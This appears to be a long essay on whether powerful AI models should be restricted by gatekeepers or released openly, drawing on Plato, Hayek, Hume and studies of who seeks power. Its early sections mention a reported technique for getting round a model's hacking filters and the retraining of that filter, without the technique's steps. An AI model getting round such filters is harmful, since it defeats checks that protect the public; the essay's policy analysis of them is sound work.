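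Monitoring doesn't remove the need to judge people, because it produces false alarms too. If each session by a legitimate user had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, monitoring would flag almost 19,000 of the 949,905 legitimate users over 20 sessions each. The gatekeeper would have to find about four attackers among them. But it would be judging them by what they had done, which is far more informative than an application form. OpenAI says that when its filters flag something, it can review the whole account, partly to tell persistent misuse from legitimate security work that looks similar in a single conversation.

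Revoking someone's access doesn't remove what they have already learned, so it comes too late if a single answer is enough to do the damage. In biology, the gatekeeper therefore has to rely on limiting what the model tells people. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere, so at launch it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead.

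This affected many people with ordinary questions about symptoms or test results. In August, Anthropic reported that the retrained filter was diverting about 85% fewer biology requests. But it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic planned to give them vetted access. It will then be relying again on identity and purpose for anyone it admits, in the field where one mistake could matter most.

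A filter set this broadly blocks nearly everyone who asks, so it doesn't need to recognise bad actors. On the same principle, Anthropic deliberately set its filters for hacking to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and allowed a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report it trained a new filter, which Anthropic says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding.

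The reply succeeds against premise 2, because a gatekeeper can catch long attacks partway through and withhold the most dangerous help from almost everybody. Restriction works worst against someone who has passed the vetting and needs only one answer. Its protection also weakens once an open model with the same abilities comes out, which currently takes months.

### Who checks the gatekeeper

The powers a gatekeeper uses against bad actors also work against everyone else. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor Fable 5, and it admits that this has been costly. It also limits the model by deciding which questions a biologist may ask. A gatekeeper can revoke a competitor's or a critic's access as easily as a spy's. If it doesn't have to prove that users are bad actors before cutting them off, they have little protection when it is wrong or has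 motives of its own.

The people who lost Fable 5 in June had done nothing to deserve it. The government gave Anthropic no detailed reason, and Anthropic was as powerless against the government as its customers were against Anthropic. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when access returned that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That could mean a better filter or something more political. In its account, Anthropic mentions the new filter and promises of closer cooperation, including earlier government access to new models.

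Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a way round a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each one by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This would make government decisions easier to criticise, but Anthropic and its partners would be writing the standard for judging their own products.

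Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, which gives them a commercial interest in how access is restricted. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that the result could be "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition in the name of safety. The article also reports that supporters of open models value them because no single company can control who uses them.

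A gatekeeper that acts arbitrarily can also defeat its own purpose by driving people to models that nobody monitors. Dawn reported that the June restrictions led some businesses to consider open models more seriously. It also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that fall probably had other causes, such as price, because the order came only on 12 June.

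Given this rejoinder, a defender of restriction has to trust the gatekeeper or find some way of holding them to account, though screening may still stop bad actors. A later section covers who the gatekeeper is likely to be. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have given the company a way to challenge the order. It would help a customer whom Anthropic had banned by mistake only if it also covered the company's decisions.

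## The argument that those who seek power are the least fit to hold it

Someone who loses access to a closed model has to hope that the people who made the decision are fair. The case against restriction gives a reason to doubt that they are. Its Premise 4 is that those who end up in charge will disproportionately be power-seekers, who are unfit for the job. The idea is about 2,400 years old, and its best-known versions differ in substance.

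### Plato's reluctant rulers

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says he is certain that rulers hold office willingly. Socrates disagrees. He argues that a doctor's skill benefits the patient, and that a doctor who also makes money is using a second skill, earning a wage. He says that ruling properly likewise benefits the people being ruled, so anyone who takes on their troubles expects something in return, whether money, honour, or avoiding a penalty for refusing.

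Socrates argues that money won't persuade good people to rule, because they don't want to look like hirelings or thieves, and honour won't either, because they don't crave it. They rule to avoid the penalty for refusing, which is chiefly "to be governed by someone worse". He adds that in a city of good men, people would compete to avoid office as eagerly as they now compete to get it.

If ruling well brings the ruler nothing, anyone eager to rule probably wants something else out of it. That suspicion is reasonable but not proof, because some people might enjoy governing well, as some doctors enjoy medicine.

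Plato returns to the subject in Book VII, where the rulers are philosophers who would rather go on studying. Socrates says the state whose rulers are most reluctant to govern is always the best governed, and the one whose rulers are most eager is the worst. In his view, people who lack a good life go into politics to get one at the public's expense. They then fight over office, and the fighting ruins both them and the state.

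Plato requires more of his rulers than reluctance. They must also understand government better than anyone else, have a better life to go back to, and have passed long tests of hardship, danger and pleasure. The founders of the city choose them and compel them to serve. The scheme therefore needs founders who already have power and are excellent judges of character, but if premise 3 is true, nobody can judge people that reliably.

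### Hayek on why the worst get on top

In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that the totalitarian system itself would bring the unscrupulous to the top. He was answering people who thought that totalitarian states were cruel only because thugs happened to run them, and that decent people could run the same system well.

He gave three reasons why a group large and united enough to impose its plan on everyone else would probably come from the worst elements of society. Educated people tend to disagree about values, so the largest group that does agree will have low standards. A would-be dictator can enlarge that group with docile and gullible people, who will accept any creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. People also find it easier to agree on hating an enemy than on a positive plan.

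These three reasons are about how a dictator gathers a mass following, though the chapter's title sounds like a general rule about ambition. They explain little about who comes to run an AI company, which needs investors and engineers but not millions of people who share a creed.

Later in the chapter, Hayek makes the more relevant point that people with ordinary morals avoid the many jobs in a totalitarian state that require cruelty, deception or spying, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". He quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought the people in power in such a state were about as likely to dislike power as an extremely tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

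Knight's comparison works because a whipping-master's job requires cruelty. Selling a language model does not. But if a government or company used AI to spy on people and control them, employees with scruples would tend to leave, and less scrupulous people would replace them. A milder form of this selection might also occur at a company that promoted managers for cutting corners on safety tests.

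### Adams's joke

Douglas Adams wrote in his comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) that the people keenest to rule others are "ipso facto, those least suited to do it", and that nobody who manages to become President should have the job. The Mises Institute reprinted the passage in *Wisdom on Governance*, apparently in earnest, as addressing the most fundamental questions of social science. The institute promotes the Austrian school of economics, to which Hayek belonged.

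Plato treated eagerness to rule as a bad sign, but Adams's "ipso facto" ("by that very fact") means that wanting to rule itself makes people unsuited to it, with no exceptions. The line is funny partly because it exaggerates, and anyone who uses it as a serious argument has to defend the exaggeration.

Adams also saw the difficulty, and asks who can rule if nobody who wants to is allowed to. In the novel, the ruler of the universe is a man who doesn't know he rules it and isn't convinced that there is a universe outside his home. He has no ambition, but he would make a hopeless gatekeeper for AI.

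A related worry in the AI debate is how few people are in charge. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but warns that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. That would be a problem even if the people running those companies were no worse than anyone else, and according to Premise 4 they probably are worse.

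### Attraction, competition and corruption

People who repeat the saying often treat three claims as one: that power attracts bad people, that competition for power favours them, and that having power makes people worse.

Plato's remarks in Book VII are mainly about attraction. Adams starts with attraction, but his line about getting oneself made President is about competition, because he faults the winners for being able to win. Hayek covers both, because the jobs he describes put off decent people and reward the ruthless. Most of his chapter is about who gains power, but he heads it with Lord Acton's remark that "absolute power corrupts absolutely", which is about corruption.

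The three claims call for different remedies. If power attracts the wrong people, it would help to recruit people who didn't apply, or even to draw lots. If competition favors the wrong people, the rules need to change so that beating rivals counts for less and a good record counts for more. Neither remedy does much about corruption, because a well-chosen ruler would still get worse in office. Even Plato's philosophers would be at risk if they stayed long enough. Shorter terms or smaller powers would help more with corruption.

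Any of the three claims could be true without the others. The next section covers studies of who seeks power and who gets it, which are better evidence than the sayings.

### How strong the selection effect is

A *selection effect* is a difference between a group's make-up and the population's, caused by who tries to join and who gets in. Suppose 5% of people are domineering, meaning they like controlling others for its own sake, and 40% of domineering people seek power, compared with 5% of everyone else. A population of 10,000 would then break down as follows:

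| | Domineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 9,500 |
| Seek power | 200 | 475 |
| Don't seek power | 300 | 9,025 |

Of the 675 people who seek power, 200 are domineering, or about 30%. That is six times their share of the population, so suspicion of power-seekers is well founded. Yet 70% of the seekers are not domineering, even though domineering people are eight times as likely to seek power. Domineering people are outnumbered 19 to one in the population, so they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to seek power to make up most of the seekers.

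On these numbers, power-seekers are worse than average, but we can't conclude that any particular seeker is unfit. The seekers also aren't "the least fit", since most of the domineering people in the table don't seek power.

Competition and corruption could increase the share of officeholders who are domineering. Suppose that a domineering seeker is twice as likely to win as any other seeker, and that 10% of the other winners become domineering in office.

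| Group | Domineering |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 5% |
| People who seek power | 30% |
| People who win it | 46% |
| The same people after some time in office | 51% |

No single step in this example makes most of the group domineering, but the three together bring domineering people to a slim majority. Anyone defending the strong version of the saying should therefore argue for all three claims. However, the percentages are invented, and smaller ones would leave domineering people well short of a majority.

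Being worse than average also doesn't show that someone would do great harm. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post about superintelligent AI, argues that the fewer people control the most advanced AI at first, the better, and that most people now in positions of power would bring about very good, though not ideal, outcomes. This is a very optimistic guess about how people would behave once nobody could stop them, and if power corrupts, their past conduct is a poor guide. Still, the post shows that premise 4 doesn't compare the harm these people would do with the harm from bad actors whom open release would equip. The post also allows that spreading less dangerous models widely might well be helpful.

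### Objections and replies

Some people seek power to do good with it. A doctor might campaign to become health minister because she wants fewer children to die, and a researcher might want to run an AI company because he thinks he would make it more careful. In the example, such people could be among the 475 seekers who aren't domineering. A defender of the saying can reply that domineering people claim good purposes too, and outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart. Sincerity doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Hayek thought that many ordinary supporters of totalitarian states were unselfishly devoted to an ideal, and that this devotion made them approve of terrible acts.

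Choosing reluctant people instead is hard because anyone can pretend to be reluctant. Once ambitious candidates know that voters or a company's board prefer people who don't want the job, they will turn down the first offer. Gatekeepers have the same trouble with users who lie about why they want a model. Giving up power is more convincing than saying you don't want it, but only people who have already held power can be judged that way.

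Genuinely reluctant people may also be bad at the job. Suppose that 30% of seekers are competent to run an AI company, compared with 5% of non-seekers, perhaps because the seekers have spent years preparing. Suppose too that competence is unrelated to being domineering. Then about 21% of seekers are both competent and not domineering, compared with only about 5% of non-seekers, so a randomly chosen seeker is about four times as likely to be fit for the job as a randomly chosen non-seeker.

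The same numbers also support the case against seekers. About 9% of seekers are both competent and domineering, compared with 0.16% of non-seekers, so a random seeker is more than fifty times as likely to be a capable tyrant. Whether to prefer seekers therefore depends on which failure would be worse. Incompetence is usually the bigger worry in a small charity, but if the position controls an AI that could overpower everyone else, a capable tyrant might be much worse than a well-meaning but incompetent person. However, an incompetent person who lets such an AI get out of control could be just as bad.

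Plato himself also objects that someone has to decide, and that good people who refuse leave the decision to worse ones. A popular paraphrase, which Popik traces back to at least the 1950s in *The penalty for not participating in politics is to be governed by your inferiors*, turns his remark into a call for everyone to take part. In the example, if half of the 475 seekers who are not domineering withdrew because they believed that those who seek power are the least fit to hold it, the domineering share of the remaining seekers would rise from 30% to 46%, making that belief more nearly true.

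But fear of someone worse is also a convenient reason for taking power. Suppose five companies each build a dangerous model because each believes it would handle the model better than any of the other four. At least four must be wrong. Plato avoids this problem by having the founders of his city judge the candidates, while AI companies mostly judge themselves.

The people who hold a model's weights decide whether to publish them, and their decision binds everyone, including people who would have voted against it. A defender of openness may answer that nobody needs to rule, because once everyone has the model, no one decides who may use it. That is true after the weights are published, but it doesn't apply to the decision to publish them. If power-seekers are unfit to decide who gets access, it is hard to see why we should trust them to decide that everybody does.

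The argument also applies to people who campaign to spread AI. They want to influence what billions of people can do, and some of them run companies that would benefit. Anyone who dismisses the head of a closed laboratory as a power-seeker should be equally suspicious of a rival who publishes weights to weaken that laboratory. Campaigners can fairly reply that they are asking powerful people to give something up and would hold no special position afterwards. This reply is good from a volunteer programmer but weaker from a company whose products would sell better. In either case, a person's motives don't determine whether open release is safer.

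Users pose a similar problem. If domineering people are eight times as likely to seek power, they may also be keener than most to download a model that offers it. Under restriction, few of the 200 domineering seekers would control the weights, but under open release all of them could have a copy. They might do less harm because other people would have copies too, but that depends on how well those people could defend themselves, and we can't learn that from counting who wants power.

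### Supposing every man a knave

The philosopher David Hume offered a way to deal with rulers without judging their characters. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorsed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who acts only for private interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the American constitution, later took the maxim from Hume's essay.

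Hume's explanation was that people behave worse in public life than in private. Concern for their honour restrains individuals, but members of a party can count on its approval for anything that serves the party. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public.

This approach doesn't require knowing whether 5% or 50% of AI executives are domineering. The people designing a company's controls can ask what a domineering executive could do with the weights, who would find out, and who could stop it. These controls slow down honest executives as well as dishonest ones, but they don't depend on spotting the dishonest ones beforehand.

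Sharing a decision among several people is one such check. If each member of a five-person board has an independent 30% chance of being domineering, there is about a 16% chance that most members are, roughly half the risk with a single ruler. Hume gives a reason not to rely on this: people on the same board may back each other up. He wanted to divide power between separate bodies so that each would serve the public's interest by pursuing its own.

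Hume also noticed that the formal checks on power may not be the ones that work. The House of Commons controlled the money, so in theory it could have taken over every other part of the government. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give out, and most members would have lost out if the Crown could no longer do so. Opponents called this corruption, but he thought some degree of it was necessary to preserve the constitution. Similarly, someone assessing an AI company would have to look beyond its charter and find out who pays the board members and what they would lose by opposing the chief executive.

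However, defenders of open release who follow Hume's maxim and suppose every executive to be a knave should suppose the same of everyone who downloads a model. This matters most when a model could help one person start an epidemic. Courts, regulators and employees can at least try to restrain a company that holds the weights, but nobody can do the same to millions of strangers who have their own copies.

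## What studies find about who seeks power and who gets it

Economists and psychologists now have some ways of measuring character, which Hume's readers did not, but they have mostly studied students, managers and public employees, not the heads of AI companies. Their results bear on all three parts of the old saying: who is attracted to power, who wins the competition for it, and whether it corrupts them.

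### Students who cheat at dice

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) provides some of the best evidence on who is drawn to power. The study tested 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning more for higher numbers. No one could prove that a student had lied about a particular roll, but a student who reported far too many fives and sixes had probably lied. About 34% of the students reported totals that only 1% of honest players would reach.

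The students who cheated more were keener to work for the government. Those whose total was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. Students who kept more of the money they could have given to charity also tended to prefer government work.

To test whether cheating at dice predicts corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna had tracked through surprise visits for another study. Nurses with above-average dice totals were about seven percentage points more likely to be missing from work while drawing their pay. The nurses' totals were unrelated to the attendance of doctors at the same health centres, so badly run centres probably don't explain the result.

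*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite in Denmark. The researchers tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. Students earned about 33 cents each time the reported number matched the roll.

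An honest student guesses right one time in six, or about 6.7 times in 40. If a student cheats in a fraction c of the rolls and claims a correct guess each time, the expected share of correct guesses is 1/6 + (5/6)c. Solving for c gives

c = (6/5) × (share of correct guesses − 1/6)

The average student reported 20.7 correct guesses, so the average cheating rate was about 42%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, and the others 46%.

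| | India | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Students who wanted public jobs | Cheated more | Cheated less |
| Students who gave more to charity | Less keen on public jobs | Keener on public jobs |
| Link between ability and cheating | None found | None found |

The published versions of both studies, Hanna and Wang (2017) and Barfort and colleagues (2019), have the same main results as the earlier versions. If power or public office simply attracted dishonest people, the studies should not have found opposite results in the two countries.

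### What differed between India and Denmark

Pay partly explains why dishonest students in Denmark were less drawn to government jobs. New graduates in the fields that Barfort and colleagues studied earn about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector. Students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public administration. The dishonest students were especially likely to want jobs in finance, the best-paid option. In many developing countries, by contrast, government jobs pay considerably better than private ones.

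Barfort and colleagues tested the effect of pay by asking students to choose between their favourite public job and their favourite private job at different salaries. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. At the actual pay gap, the difference in cheating was nine percentage points. Once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, the students who chose it were less honest than those who chose the private job.

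These choices were hypothetical, and the figures at the extremes are imprecise because few students picked the worse-paid job when the pay gap was very large. But among the same students, whether the pool of applicants was honest or dishonest depended on the salary.

The opportunity to take bribes probably matters too, because a dishonest person can expect to make more from an office where bribes are common and punishment is rare. Neither team varied that opportunity, so they did not test this explanation. The two groups of students also studied different subjects and differed in many other ways, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the effects of all these differences. A small Indonesian study that both teams cite found no link in either direction.

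The effect in Denmark was also modest. Whether a student wanted to work in public administration explains less than 2% of the variation in cheating. Government recruits chosen at random from these students would have cheated at the average rate of 42%, and self-selection lowered that to 36%.

Most of these students wanted a job, such as processing planning applications, rather than power over other people. That makes them a poor proxy for people who want to run a country or an AI company. A few will get power anyway, since about 40% of Danish members of parliament have degrees in one of the three subjects.

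### Who gets picked as a leader

Research on competition is more relevant to the question because it looks at who wins. Much of it concerns narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools many earlier studies, separates becoming a leader from being a good one. It measures how each relates to narcissism as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

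Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, the correlation between narcissism and being seen as a leader was 0.16. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, the correlation with being an effective leader was 0.03, or practically nothing. The results also varied with who was judging:

| Judgement | Correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|
| Seen as a leader by people who had known them less than a week | 0.18 |
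| Seen as a leader by people who had known them longer | 0.09 |
| Rated effective by supervisors | 0.04 |
| Rated effective by colleagues | 0.02 |
| Rated effective by subordinates | 0.12 |
| Rated effective by themselves | 0.29 |

Narcissists rate their own leadership far higher than their supervisors and colleagues do. They also seem to impress people more at first than later, although the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. In an earlier study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, members of discussion groups at first called the narcissists among them confident and entertaining, but after several weeks called them hostile, arrogant and cold.

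Suppose that a tenth of people become leaders and that both narcissism and success follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.16, the most narcissistic tenth of people would supply about 16% of the leaders, so they would be about 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to become one. In the previous section's invented example, domineering people were twice as likely to win, and they made up a slim majority of officeholders after some time in office. If 1.7 replaces two, they make up just under half. This is only a rough check, because narcissism isn't quite the same as liking to control people, but it suggests that the example was somewhat pessimistic.

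Extraversion seems to explain the whole link between narcissism and leadership, because outgoing people tend to be more narcissistic and are also more likely to become leaders. The correlation between narcissism and extraversion is 0.55, and between extraversion and being seen as a leader 0.33. Multiplying them gives 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 correlation between narcissism and leadership. People apparently choose leaders who are talkative and assertive, and get some extra narcissists as a result. This is less sinister than the process Hayek described, in which an organisation promotes people because they are willing to do bad things.

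The evidence on psychopathy is similar. In business, psychopathic tendencies usually mean a mixture of impulsiveness, little concern for others, and boldness, rather than violence. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples. In a summary for SPSP, the personality and social psychology society, Landay and Harms wrote that people with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become business leaders and slightly less productive as leaders, and that their employees strongly disliked them. In a 2018 Iowa State University release, Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

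Landay and Harms found that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies got lower ratings as leaders. They concluded that employers fail to screen out potentially destructive men. They also suggest that moderate boldness may help a leader make difficult decisions, and Grijalva and colleagues found signs that a moderate level of narcissism works best. If so, a company that rejected everyone who showed these traits at all would lose some good leaders.

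### How small advantages add up

One fair defense of the old saying is that these studies each cover a single contest, while a chief executive has usually won a series of contests for jobs, money and allies. Two thirds of the samples on narcissism and becoming a leader consisted of undergraduates, many of them in group discussions with no appointed leader.

If the most narcissistic tenth of people had the same 1.7-fold advantage in each of five promotions, their share would rise from 10% at the bottom to about 60% at the top. With a 1.3-fold advantage, roughly what the figure for longer acquaintance implies, it would rise to about 30%. A weak effect in a student discussion is therefore compatible with a strong one at the top of a large organisation.

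In the samples of working leaders that Grijalva and colleagues studied, narcissism scores varied 97% as much as in the test publishers' reference samples. This counts against very strong selection for narcissism, because if the trait had helped people through round after round of selection, the leaders' scores would bunch together at the high end. The finding is reassuring about managers in general, but the few people at the very top could be extreme with hardly any effect on the results from a sample of ordinary managers.

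Competition for office can also favour good qualities. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with the people they represent, using records that included the military's tests of conscripts. On average, the politicians were more intelligent and had scored higher for leadership, even when the researchers allowed for family background. They also came from a wide range of social classes.

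However, neither the Indian nor the Danish study found that abler students cheated less, and Hanna and Wang concluded that an entrance exam would leave the honesty of India's recruits about the same. A contest can therefore be good at finding capable people without favoring trustworthy ones.

### Whether power makes people worse

Power may corrupt officeholders, or those who behave badly may have been just as bad before they took office. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to randomly give some people more power than others and compare how they behave.

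In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put participants in charge of groups in games played for real money and let them decide what everyone earned. Leaders could choose a payout that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders chose these selfish payouts more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more options to choose from.

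A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power. This suggests that choosing a good person is not enough to make a powerful position safe. But a laboratory game can only show how people use a little power for a short time, not how ten years of being flattered and obeyed would change them.

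The Indian nurses provide mixed evidence from real careers. Nurses who had worked for the government longer cheated more at dice, as we would expect if the job corrupted them. But the difference might also exist because honest nurses had left, or because the government had hired a different sort of person in earlier years. Nurses who had stayed longer at the same health centre cheated less. Hanna and Wang suggest that dishonest staff may be better at arranging transfers to desirable posts, or that health centres are better at keeping honest nurses.

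The nurses as a group also cheated much less than the students. About 9% of the nurses reported totals so high that only 1% of honest players would reach them, compared with 34% of the students. But the nurses played for sweets at work, while the students played for cash, so the difference doesn't show that public service had made the nurses more honest.

Power may also bring out traits a person already has. PsyPost (2023) reported a study that measured meanness, one of the components of psychopathy, in team leaders. Among leaders with a lot of power, mean leaders received lower ratings of team performance from their subordinates than other leaders did. The study was a survey, not an experiment, and subordinates may rate their team lower because they dislike the boss. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that a nasty person does more harm with more power.

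### Choosing leaders by lot

A lottery picks people regardless of whether they want a job or are good at winning one, so it should produce leaders about as honest as the pool they come from. Whether they would be more honest than the leaders they replace depends on who would otherwise have come forward. Among the Danish students, a lottery for public jobs would have replaced volunteers who cheated 36% of the time with average students who cheated 42% of the time. In Bangalore it should have helped, because the volunteers were less honest than average.

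A lottery also loses the benefits of competition. If Sweden chose its politicians by lot from the whole population, they would be less able. One way to limit this loss is to hold an ordinary contest for places on a shortlist and then draw the winner at random.

In *How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) compared leaders who had won a competition, leaders chosen by lot, and leaders drawn by lot from a competitively chosen shortlist. Drawing lots from a shortlist reduced hubris compared with competition alone. A likely reason is that leaders who know luck decided the last step find it harder than outright winners to believe that they deserve whatever power they get.

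The board of an AI company could use this method to choose between three qualified candidates for chief executive. It wouldn't help if the contest had already filled the shortlist with ruthless people. It also doesn't apply to founders, who give themselves the job by starting the company. A government could more easily use it to fill places on a body that oversees AI companies, since many people are qualified for that work and nobody has a prior claim to it.

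Personality tests are a less promising remedy. Hanna and Wang asked nurses whether they agreed with statements about bribery and promotion, and the answers did not predict which nurses skipped work. The dice task did predict this, but probably only because the nurses didn't know what it was for. If employers used it to choose chief executives, candidates would soon learn to report a believable number of sixes. A better safeguard might be to rely on people who have known a candidate for years. Narcissists are most charming at first, so a founder's former colleagues know more about him than an investor who backs him after a few meetings.

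### The person and the office

We can learn little about rare tyrants from any of this research. If one person in a thousand would do terrible things with great power, a sample the size of Barfort's would include no such person about 42% of the time. Even if it included one or two, they would barely affect the average.

An effect that is modest on average can also be larger at the extremes. If the correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader held across the whole scale, the most narcissistic one in a thousand people would have about a 23% chance of becoming leaders, compared with 10% for people in general. Nobody knows whether it does, because no study has included enough people that narcissistic. Findings about the average manager offer little reassurance about a position that lets one person do irreversible harm.

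Character matters a good deal once someone is in office, because people in the same situation behave very differently. Barfort and colleagues estimated that around 15% of the students they tested hardly cheated at all, while around 20% cheated practically every time, though all of them faced the same temptation and had no chance of being exposed. The nurses Hanna and Wang studied had the same job and rules, but the ones who cheated at dice skipped work more.

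But the kind of people who apply for an office seems to depend mostly on its pay and what it allows them to do. Dishonest students preferred government jobs in India and avoided them in Denmark, and a large enough pay rise reversed the Danish pattern, at least in theory. This weakens premise 4 as a general law about power, but supports the narrower claim that jobs with high pay and little supervision will attract a worse set of applicants than jobs with lower pay and closer supervision.

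Barfort and colleagues point out that raising pay can still reduce corruption in some places, because well-paid officials have more to lose if they are caught. That works only if they are likely to be caught. A top job at a leading AI company now pays extremely well and comes with power that few outsiders can check, so in those two respects it is more like the Indian posts than the Danish ones. This is a reason to be wary of people who compete for such jobs today, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who joined when the work was obscure and poorly paid. Even so, Bendahan's results suggest that an honest early recruit could become less honest as the job became more powerful.

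## Whether open release keeps AI from power-seekers

Keeping powerful models closed makes the jobs of controlling them more valuable. If jobs with high pay and little supervision attract worse applicants, this could gradually put worse people in charge of the models. Howard made roughly this argument in 2023. Zuckerberg argued in 2026 that a few holders of very powerful AI would be dangerous whatever their intentions. Both concluded that wide access is safer, but that follows only if giving the model to everyone reduces what the people at the top can do with it.

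### A prize for the ambitious

Howard was criticising a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. He argued that most people would reach a model only through a restricted service, while the few with the weights could use it for anything. Anyone who cared about power or money would need the weights to compete. Some would get them by bribery or blackmail. Others would train their own for "$100m or so", which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The rest would try to reach the top of a company that had a model, or of the government department that decided who could have one. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

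This is a better argument than the old saying about power because it can hold even if some leaders are fit, as long as a more valuable position attracts more people who want it for the wrong reasons. The Danish students fit this pattern, since the dishonest ones began to prefer public jobs once the hypothetical pay was high enough. Howard also limits the argument to a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful. He thought licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if progress stalled.

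The argument about theft does little to support release. A criminal who steals a closed model gets what release would have given him without the theft. Theft does show that restrictions can fail, but the reply that honest people should therefore have the model too repeats the argument about defenders from an earlier section.

Open release would stop ambitious people from seeking control of AI companies only if everyone always had the newest model and the means to run it. Nobody needs power to get a model that anyone can download, but the head of an AI company also controls its staff, its computers and its next model. An ambitious person will want that job as long as the unreleased model is better than the public one.

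### An "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders fought over control of a company whose stated aim was to spread AI widely. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, much of it made public by Musk's lawsuit against the company. In June 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that they should use AI for "individual empowerment" and that a distributed future seemed the safest. In the same email, he proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

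OpenAI's founders qualified their public promise of openness within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message from someone who cited Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay and thought OpenAI's approach was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success, though sharing was useful for recruitment until then. Musk answered "Yup".

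By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise money for computing power. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a 16-person board. On 20 September, Sutskever and fellow founder Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long email about their doubts. OpenAI (2024) published the email in full.

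Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most things. Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create such an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. He had told them that he hated being a chief executive, but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Plato, who thought that the best rulers were reluctant ones, would probably have been more reassured by Musk's dislike of the job than by his reason for wanting the title.

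They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted that they had avoided the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial return. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. He resigned as co-chair the following February, and Altman became chief executive.

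OpenAI chose which emails to publish and had an obvious interest in making Musk look bad, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported the same email from the court case. The exchange shows that people who all claimed to oppose concentrated power couldn't agree, after less than two years together, on who could be trusted with it. It doesn't show that any of the four was unfit. This fits Howard's prediction about a prize, except that OpenAI's policy at the time was to give away its research. That policy didn't prevent the struggle, because the founders were competing for control of the company and the money it would raise.

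### How much harm an unfit holder could do

Most people who want to run an AI company would not become tyrants, so the case for fearing them depends largely on a few extreme ones. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) defines malevolent people as those with very strong narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian (manipulative and self-serving) traits. Its main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. It argues that such people often reach power, perhaps because they are obsessed with it, and that advanced AI could let one of them rule permanently and unchecked.

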